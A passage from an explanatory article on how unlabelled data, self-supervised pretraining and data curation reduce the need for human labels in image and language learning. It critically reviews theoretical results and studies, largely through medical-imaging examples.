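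More recent work suggests that unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but that the useful information in it can be hard to extract. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, consider accuracy guarantees that somebody could verify from unlabelled data alone. Suppose a method designed for one hospital's images achieves such a guarantee with m labels. In the worst case, a supervised method not designed for those images needs on the order of m² labels to come close to it. A semi-supervised method needs only m labels, plus on the order of m² unlabelled images. For m = 200, ignoring constants, that is 200 labels instead of 40,000.

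However, Dughmi and Pour prove that a general-purpose method would need an impractical number of runs to achieve most of their method's label saving if all it can do is repeatedly run a training program that finds the rule that best fits a set of labelled examples. This is true even if the method knows P(x) exactly.

These limits describe worst cases. The cut-off in the heart example could be anywhere, but real diseases often change images in ways that make them fall into groups. We cannot work out from the theorems how often that happens.

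### Cause and effect

The direction of cause and effect can suggest when to expect such groups. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that unlabelled data does not help in predicting an effect from its cause, but may help in predicting a cause from its effect.

Suppose a program predicts lung cancer from how much people smoke. Tobacco affects the lungs in the same way whether a town has many smokers or few, so a survey of smoking habits without diagnoses doesn't help estimate the risk at a given level of smoking. Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally that P(x) carries no information about P(y | x) when x causes y. Unlabelled data can help when y causes x. If a program detects fluid from an X-ray, for example, the fluid causes the white area in the image, so X-rays with and without fluid may form separate groups that can be found without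 labels. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

The argument depends on the distribution of the causes being independent of the mechanism that turns them into effects, and on no hidden factor influencing both cause and effect. To test it, Schölkopf and colleagues sorted datasets from earlier studies by causal direction. Among the datasets for predicting a number, they classed seven as running from effect to cause, and unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven (p = 0.0156, the lowest value the test can give with seven datasets). In the nine they classed as running from cause to effect, they found no clear benefit (p = 0.65). The evidence from classification was weaker, because only one dataset in a group of eight and three in a group of 26 ran from cause to effect. The sorting also relied on the researchers'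 own judgement.

Later work partly supports the claim. *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2015) proves it for a simple setting with no noise, in which the output always rises with the input. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

Doctors often diagnose a disease from its causes and effects together, such as a patient's age and a blood test. *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption* (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019) shows that the useful information in unlabelled data then lies in how the effects vary with the causes. Suppose a blood value rises with age in healthy people and falls with age in sick people, and a study includes only people in their thirties and seventies. An ordinary clustering program may separate the young from the old, which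 gives an error of about 50% if half of each age group is sick. A program that looks for two different relationships between age and blood value can find the right groups.

For medical images, the causal direction between image and label can depend on what the label means. A disease causes changes in a scan, but a radiologist draws an outline in response to the scan. In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020), Daniel Castro, Ian Walker and Ben Glocker therefore class outlining as prediction from cause to effect, where unlabelled scans should not be expected to help. Yet pretraining on unannotated tape clearly improved Rijpkema and colleagues' network for outlining traces. One possible explanation is that the expert's outlines closely follow real hairs and fibres, which did cause the image. Another is that pretraining makes a deep network easier to train, which the causal argument does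 not consider.

### Why images alone cannot separate their causes

Some researchers hoped that unsupervised learning could produce a disentangled embedding, in which each number tracks one underlying factor, such as heart size or the amount of fluid. A hospital might then need very few labels, because it would only have to find the number that tracks the factor it wants to measure. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised learning of such an embedding is impossible without assumptions about both the data and the learning method.

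A small example shows why. Let h be heart size and f the amount of fluid, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that they are independent and follow bell curves. Then the two mixtures

(h + f)/√2 and (h − f)/√2

are also independent and follow the same bell curves. One can describe every X-ray equally well by h and f or by the two mixtures, and both descriptions predict exactly the same collection of images. A program that has only the images cannot tell which pair a radiologist would consider real. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any set of independent factors there are infinitely many such alternatives, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

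They also trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven collections of simple images, such as drawn shapes and toy objects. The random starting weights and the training settings affected the results more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled networks without labels, and no evidence that these networks needed fewer labels for later tasks.

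The theorem does not rule out positive results under stronger assumptions. According to *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026), a program can recover the factors if they influence the image in sufficiently separate ways and at most one of them follows a bell curve. This is better described as an example of the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary than as a challenge to the impossibility result, which is how the paper presents it. Heart size and fluid in the example above would still not meet the conditions, since both follow bell curves. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) describes the weaker goal of recovering only coarse ranges of each factor, such as "small" and "large". This is possible if the factors' distribution has sharp jumps in the right places.

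Entangled factors need not be much of a problem for label efficiency. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, so it can recover h by adding the two mixtures and dividing by √2. It fails only if the embedding has mixed the factors in a more complicated way or lost one of them.

### A guarantee for contrastive learning

Contrastive learning gives altered copies of one image similar embeddings, and the choice of alterations introduces an assumption. Jeff HaoChen and colleagues analysed a variant of the contrastive loss in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) and worked out when this assumption is enough for a linear classifier to do well.

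Their proof treats every possible altered copy as a point, and connects two points if the copies could have come from the same original. Two X-rays with fluid may look quite different, but a chain of similar copies can still link them. The guarantee has three main conditions:

1. The alterations rarely hide the class. The share of copies from which one cannot recover the original's class, α (alpha), has to be small.
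2. The copies within each class are well connected. If the embedding has k numbers, then however one divides all the copies into k/2 pieces, at least one piece loses a share ρ (rho) or more of its connections.
3. The network is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss, and has enough unlabelled images to learn from.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the best linear classifier is then at most

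α / ρ²

With α = 0.1% and ρ = 0.2, this is 2.5%. Now suppose that 4% of the X-rays in an archive show a small nodule, and that half of all random crops miss it. Those crops look healthy, so α is 2% and the limit rises to 50%. The network may still work, but the guarantee is useless, because always answering "no nodule" would be wrong only 4% of the time.

HaoChen and colleagues' conditions are more realistic than those of an earlier guarantee by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2019), which treated two copies of one image as if they were independent images of the same class. But in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues point out that copies of different photographs may hardly ever coincide. The chains then break and HaoChen's guarantee becomes uninformative, although contrastive learning often still works. Saunshi and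 colleagues also found that networks of different designs could reach similar contrastive losses but differ greatly on later tasks. Part of the connection between P(x) and the labels therefore comes from the network's design, which makes it treat similar images alike even when no chain of copies links them.

### Newell and Deng: how the benefit changes as labels grow

Unlabelled data cannot take a program beyond the best possible classifier, so a supervised network should catch up once it has enough labels. Alejandro Newell and Jia Deng measured how soon this happens in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?* (2020). They used computer-generated pictures of objects, which gave them as many correct labels as they wanted and control over texture, colour, lighting and viewpoint. Their measure of the benefit was

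utility = (labels needed from scratch / labels used after pretraining) − 1

If a pretrained network with 1,000 labels is as accurate as a network trained from scratch with 3,000, the utility is 2.

Utility was highest when labels were few, and it usually fell to about zero before the network trained from scratch reached its best accuracy. After that, more labels still improved both networks, but pretraining no longer reduced the number needed. The ranking of the pretraining methods also changed between tasks, such as naming an object and estimating its distance. This fits the theory, since the same images can be informative for one question and not for another.

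Later medical results often follow the same course. On Hommyo and colleagues' chest X-rays, for example, the advantage had become negligible by 100 labels. But the point at which it disappears varies widely. REMEDIS was still ahead at detecting cancer in lymph nodes even with all the second site's labels. In theory, supervised learning should catch up eventually, but it may need more labels than a hospital can afford.

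### Oliver and colleagues: unlabelled images of the wrong things

Most of the theory assumes that labelled and unlabelled images come from the same source. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Avital Oliver and colleagues at Google tested what happens when they do not. They trained networks to tell six kinds of animal apart using 400 labelled photographs of each animal, and added unlabelled photographs from four categories. In some versions all four categories were among the six animals, and in others some or all were different things, such as trucks and ships.

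As the mismatch grew, the benefit shrank, and some methods became less accurate than a network trained on the labelled photographs alone. This may happen because, under the cluster assumption, a semi-supervised program treats a group of trucks as one of the six animals and moves the boundaries between the animals to fit. Retinal scans and CT slices did milder harm of this kind to Krones's chest X-ray network. In their survey of semi-supervised learning, Chen and colleagues treat unlabelled data with unknown classes as a separate "open-set" problem. Hospital archives often present this problem because they contain diseases that are not among the labels.

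Oliver and colleagues also compared semi-supervised learning with ordinary pretraining. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 4,000 labels, a carefully tuned supervised network had an error rate of 20.3%. The best semi-supervised method reduced this to 13.1%. Pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs reduced it to 12.1%, without using any of the unlabelled images.

Unlabelled images can harm a model's performance, so developers need labels to check whether the images are helping. Researchers have often used many labels for this in benchmarks. In a common test on photographs of house numbers, they trained on 1,000 labels but chose their settings with a validation set of about 7,000. Oliver and colleagues found that with validation sets of a more realistic size, the differences between methods were too small to measure reliably.

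## Is unsupervised learning a real alternative to human labels?

For text, unsupervised learning has replaced most of the labels that developers used to collect for each new task. For images, it has replaced some, but people still have to name what a network has found, and they choose the images it learns from. Researchers disagree about how many labels it can eventually replace and whether choosing the images is a form of human supervision.

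### How much information a label carries

2018 Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have long argued that most learning has to happen without labels. One reason they give is that a label carries little information. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so all 1.28 million training labels together hold about 13 million bits, while the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had 60 million weights to set. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, about 120,000 times as many as its label.

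Hinton made this point in a 2007 talk at Google, transcribed by VoiceTube, and in 2014 he applied it to the brain. A person has about 10^14 connections between brain cells and lives for about 10^9 seconds. Setting the connections would therefore take about 100,000 pieces of information per second, and only the senses supply that much. Synced (2019) reports LeCun's version of the argument, which is that a network can be larger the more it has to predict, and that predicting human labels alone is too narrow a task.

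A network trained on labels can also ignore whatever it doesn't need to predict them. DeepMind (2019) gives the example of a network that never learns to represent the background because every label refers to the foreground. Similarly, a network trained only to detect fluid on X-rays doesn't need to represent a broken rib.

In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), LeCun and Ishan Misra compare networks with people. A small child can recognise almost any cow after seeing a few drawings, and people learn to drive in about 20 hours. They attribute this to background knowledge gained by watching the world, and propose self-supervised learning as a way to give networks similar knowledge.

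The weak point of the argument from information is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the 1.2 million bits in a photograph describe textures and noise that nobody needs, while the label's 10 bits concern exactly what the developer wants to know. LeCun now puts much of his emphasis on discarding information. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that predicting video pixel by pixel does not work well, because many details of the next frame cannot be worked out from the previous ones. He would train networks to predict embeddings that leave such details out, as I-JEPA does. But an unpredictable detail may matter. A small nodule is hard to predict from the lung around it, so a network trained this way might leave it out, whereas training with labels would teach the network to keep it.

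In an interview transcribed by VoiceTube, Hinton says he long thought early networks disappointed because they relied on labels, when the problem was "mainly a question of scale". This fits the 2012 result, which needed more labels and faster processors but no unsupervised pretraining. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI could inform our understanding of the brain* (2019) reports that he still expected most future AI systems to be unsupervised.

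LeCun still lists the need for many labelled examples as a weakness of supervised learning, for instance in his slides (LeCun, 2025). He tells Manyika that he had expected self-supervised learning to succeed, but not mainly in text. He had worked for at least ten years on predicting video, which turned out to be much harder.

### Language models

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. Given "The X-ray shows fluid around the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is

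loss = −ln(probability of the word that actually comes next)

If the next word is "lungs" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.) Every word of every document supplies a target, so nobody has to label anything. LeCun and Misra point out that this is easier than predicting video, because a model can list a probability for each possible word but there is no way to list all the possible next frames.

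Before such models, a company that wanted to sort complaints by topic had to label thousands of them and train a network for that one task. From about 2018, developers could start from a pretrained model such as Google's BERT, which had learned to fill in hidden words, and fine-tune it on a much smaller labelled set. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, users could often just describe the task in words, with few or no examples. This works because ordinary text contains examples of many tasks. Some documents pair a question with its answer or an article with its summary, so a model that predicts such documents well has to learn something about answering and summarising.

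A model trained only in this way tends to continue a text rather than help the person who wrote it. Developers therefore add human feedback afterwards. LeCun describes two kinds to Manyika. Experts write good answers, and the model trains on them as in ordinary supervised learning. People also compare or rate the model's own answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form, a second network learns to give each answer a score r. If a person prefers answer A to answer B, then

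loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)) ]

The loss is 0.31 when A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, and 1.31 when the scores are reversed. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

Training a language model on human feedback takes few labels compared with the amount of text it learns from, but they have a large effect. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train a model on answers written by people and 33,000 to train it on people's comparisons of answers, while GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

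LeCun objects that expert answers become extremely expensive as the range of questions grows, because there will always be questions that nobody covered. He makes an exception for programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the program or check the proof, so a model can improve without a human judging each answer. A computer cannot check in this way whether a shadow on an X-ray is fluid or an old scar.

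Language models are strong evidence that learning without task labels can work, but weaker evidence that it can work for images, because people wrote the text the models learn from and often included the answers in it. Chest X-rays provide comparable information only when they come with radiologists' reports, as they did for CheXzero.

### Has the loss of accuracy disappeared?

Chatterjee (2026) argues in *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* that unsupervised and self-supervised methods in biomedicine no longer sacrifice accuracy. The main numbers behind this claim come from a study of tiny holes in 3D-printed metal, *Voxel-wise segmentation for porosity investigation of additive manufactured parts* (Iuso, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024). In that study, an unsupervised network had an average precision (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.830, and a supervised one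 had 0.751.

Iuso and colleagues made five metal cylinders and one cube with deliberate flaws and scanned them with X-rays. They trained the networks on scans of the cylinders and tested them on the cube, whose scan was of poorer quality. The unsupervised network was an autoencoder, which flags whatever it fails to rebuild. For the supervised networks, a simple program labelled the cylinder scans by marking every sufficiently dark spot inside the metal. Only the cube was labelled by hand. The table shows the average precision on the cube for the autoencoder and for UNet++, the best supervised network.

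| Network | Labels used in training | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | Made by the simple program | 0.583 |
| UNet++ | Made by the autoencoder | 0.751 |
| Autoencoder | None | 0.635 |
| Autoencoder, with correction at the surface | None | 0.830 |

The 0.751 in Chatterjee's comparison is therefore the score of a network that learned to copy the autoencoder. The supervised network did much worse with the original labels, so the results favour the autoencoder more than Chatterjee's figures suggest. But no network in the table learned from expert labels, so the experiment cannot show whether an unsupervised method matches one that did. A correction for the way autoencoders blur an object's surface also accounts for 0.195 of the autoencoder's score. All the results come from a single cube.

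A hole in solid metal is also unusually easy to detect with a method that flags anything unfamiliar. Almost every irregularity inside the cube is a flaw, whereas many irregularities in a brain scan are harmless. Chatterjee describes several medical systems, including one that locates brain tumours without training on labelled tumours, but gives no figures comparing supervised and unsupervised accuracy on a medical task. In other researchers' comparisons, pretrained networks such as RETFound often matched ordinary ones, but only after fine-tuning on labels.

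### Finding traits that nobody had labelled

Chatterjee also argues that a supervised network, however accurate, can learn only what somebody thought to label, so it cannot discover a new trait. In *Hundreds of cardiac MRI traits derived using 3D diffusion autoencoders*, Ometto, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for such traits in heart scans of 71,017 people from the UK Biobank. Each scan shows one heartbeat in 50 frames. They trained an autoencoder to compress each scan into 128 numbers and rebuild the moving heart from them, then treated each number as a possible trait.

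Such numbers may not correspond to anything real, since the same images can fit many different sets of factors. Ometto and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder five times and kept only the traits that reappeared consistently, which were 182 of the 640 numbers. All 182 were associated with at least one known measurement of the heart or aorta, and 77% with at least one disease.

The traits predicted heart-related diseases about as well as standard measurements, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.77 compared with 0.61 to 0.74. Adding them to the standard measurements improved the AUC by 2.5% on average, so the traits contained some information that the measurements did not. In a genetic analysis of 47,740 people, the researchers found 89 associations between traits and common genetic variants. These fall in 42 regions of the genome (Chatterjee incorrectly writes 89), seven of which were new. One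 of the new regions is near the gene LCORL, which nobody had linked to the human heart, although mice without the gene have a slower heart rate.

*AI Research Gives Unprecedented Insight Into Heart Genetics and Structure* (AZoLifeSciences, 2024) describes an earlier study in which another team also applied unsupervised learning to more than 50,000 heart scans from the same collection and reported 49 new genetic locations. Expert labels for known diseases could not have directly produced the traits found this way, so the percentage of labels saved does not measure this benefit.

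Labels were still necessary to work out what the traits meant. Ometto and colleagues used diagnoses from medical records and existing heart measurements to find which traits went with which conditions. To see what a group of traits represented, they changed its numbers and had the autoencoder draw the result. For example, they used a model trained on known volumes to choose the numbers linked to the size of the left ventricle. Raising those numbers for five people increased the average volume of the drawn ventricle from 139 to 167 millilitres.

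People decided whom to scan, which view of the heart to record and where to crop the image, so human choices helped shape such insights, which Chatterjee attributes to the data itself rather than to human bias. Some of the genetic variants had known links to lungs and bones, probably because the cropped scans included tissue around the heart. The autoencoder had no information indicating that the researchers were interested only in the heart.

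### Marcus's doubts about the cure

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, agreed with LeCun and Hinton about the problem. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, lists the need for huge amounts of data as the first of the technique's ten weaknesses. He defines a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21 and points out that a reader can use the word at once, while deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. In one of his experiments, seven-month-old babies learned an abstract pattern from a few unlabelled examples in two minutes.

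However, he doubted that the usual unsupervised methods would help. He thought clustering and predicting the next frame of a video were useful, but that they would still need a great deal of data and would bring no progress towards open-ended reasoning or networks that people can understand. He was more interested in how children learn by setting themselves tasks, such as climbing through the gap in a chair.

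Language models have since made part of this criticism outdated. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it could generally use the words in sensible sentences. Although current models learned mostly by predicting text, they can also reason through long problems that were far too hard for models in 2018. For images, BYOL used about a tenth of the labels and came close to matching ordinary supervised training.

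Marcus was right that unsupervised learning would still need a great deal of data. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images, over a thousand times as many as the 2012 contest provided. Replacing labels with more raw data does not help where unlabelled images are scarce too. His doubt about predicting video frames has also held up reasonably well, since LeCun himself now advises against predicting pixels. The heart traits show that the numbers inside an unsupervised network still take considerable work to interpret.

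### Do people supervise a network by choosing its images?

Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that a network trained without labels may still learn from human supervision. A photographer who centres a dog in the picture has indicated what matters, and so has the person who chooses that picture for a dataset. Lao illustrates this with image searches, in which most tigers appear centred and in familiar poses, and many cups have the handle on the right.

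Contrastive learning depends on images in which a single object fills the picture, because otherwise two crops of the same image often show different things. In a street scene, one crop may show a bicycle and the other a shop window.

Lao also counted the papers with "unsupervised" in their title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, leaving out those on unsupervised domain adaptation, a separate problem. Their share peaked at nearly 4% in 2021 and fell to about 1% by 2025. He then used a language model to analyse the full text of 17,435 CVPR papers. By this measure, the share of work using unsupervised or self-supervised learning rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 22.2% in 2021 and fell to 12.9% in 2025.

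He and his assistants also read all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title. A growing share relied on a network that someone else had pretrained, most often from a few families such as DINO and CLIP. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so a method built on it can be "unsupervised" in its own training and still depend on human descriptions.

The counts do not show that unsupervised learning is failing. Lao suggests that researchers may now use it so routinely that they no longer mention it in titles, or that methods trained from scratch may look weak compared with those built on large pretrained networks. These are hypotheses, and the counts are not enough to choose between them.

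His plot of the ImageNet accuracy of DINO-type models against the number of training images bears more directly on the argument. Accuracy rises as long as the added images centre on objects, but drops when developers add more general ones. *DINOv2* (2023) offers a more controlled comparison, because its developers trained the same network for the same number of steps on different collections. They built their own collection much as DINOv3's developers later did, by searching web images for pictures similar to those in existing collections. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) puts the number of web images at 1.2 billion. The search used no labels, but people had selected the pictures that guided it, including the full ImageNet with its 22,000 categories.

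The table compares this collection with an equally large random sample from the same web images. The first three rows show the accuracy of a linear classifier, and the last shows mean IoU.

| Test | Full ImageNet (14 million) | Random web images (142 million) | Selected web images (142 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 85.9% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Plant and animal species | 81.1% | 68.0% | 82.3% |
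| Types of place | 67.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Segmentation of scenes | 46.6% | 48.5% | 47.7% |

Replacing the selected images with random ones nearly doubled the error rate on species, from 17.7% to 32.0%. A review, *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), concludes that the quality of the images mattered even more than their number. That holds for objects and species, but on whole scenes the random images did about as well or slightly better. Selection may work partly by making the training images resemble the test images. The full ImageNet contains many plants and animals, which would explain why training on it worked so well for species with a tenth as many images.

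The results support a moderate version of Lao's argument. Human selection clearly helped, yet a network trained on random web images still reached 83.3% on ImageNet. Even those random images reflected human choices, because people had taken and published them. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of centred objects, because the random and selected images differed in more than framing, such as in how many near-duplicates they contained.

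Labels can also influence a method's design. *DINOv2* notes that researchers developed most self-supervised methods by tracking accuracy on ImageNet's labelled validation images. *DINOv2* itself made a series of changes to an earlier method and checked each one in this way. Together, the changes raised nearest-neighbour accuracy from 74.5% to 82.0%.

### Replies to Lao, and what geometry can teach

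One reply is that all learning involves human choices, such as the choice of camera and loss function, so calling them supervision makes the word meaningless. Lao accepts that such choices are unavoidable and often useful. He asks researchers to disclose them, including where the images came from, how people filtered them, which pretrained networks a method uses and whether anyone tuned it on the test data. This information matters even to people who care only about performance. A hospital, for example, needs it to judge whether a result on centred photographs is likely to carry over to its scans.

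The choices also cost far less than expert labels. Radiographers position every patient in much the same way because doctors need a readable X-ray, so the archived images are already framed consistently. Even if this counts as supervision, it takes no additional time from a radiologist. Lao's argument therefore weakens the claim that networks learn without human guidance more than the claim that they can reduce the need for labels.

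Some useful assumptions do not come from people at all, as Lao himself stresses. Objects that move independently of their background can be separated by their motion, whatever the photographer intended. Geometry can likewise teach a network to estimate distance. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more in the picture than distant ones:

shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance moved / distance to the object

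If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 10 centimetres sideways between two pictures, an object 2 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 10 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. The network estimates the distance to every point in the first picture, and a program uses these estimates to predict the second picture. The loss is the difference between the predicted and the actual picture. Wrong distances usually increase the loss, so the network can learn without a person marking any distances.

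For this task, unsupervised learning can replace human labels almost completely, because the network's answers can be checked against the second picture. It works less well on blank walls, where many different distances lead to the same predicted picture, and on moving objects, for which the formula fails. Developers still need known distances to test the network, but a laser scanner can measure those.
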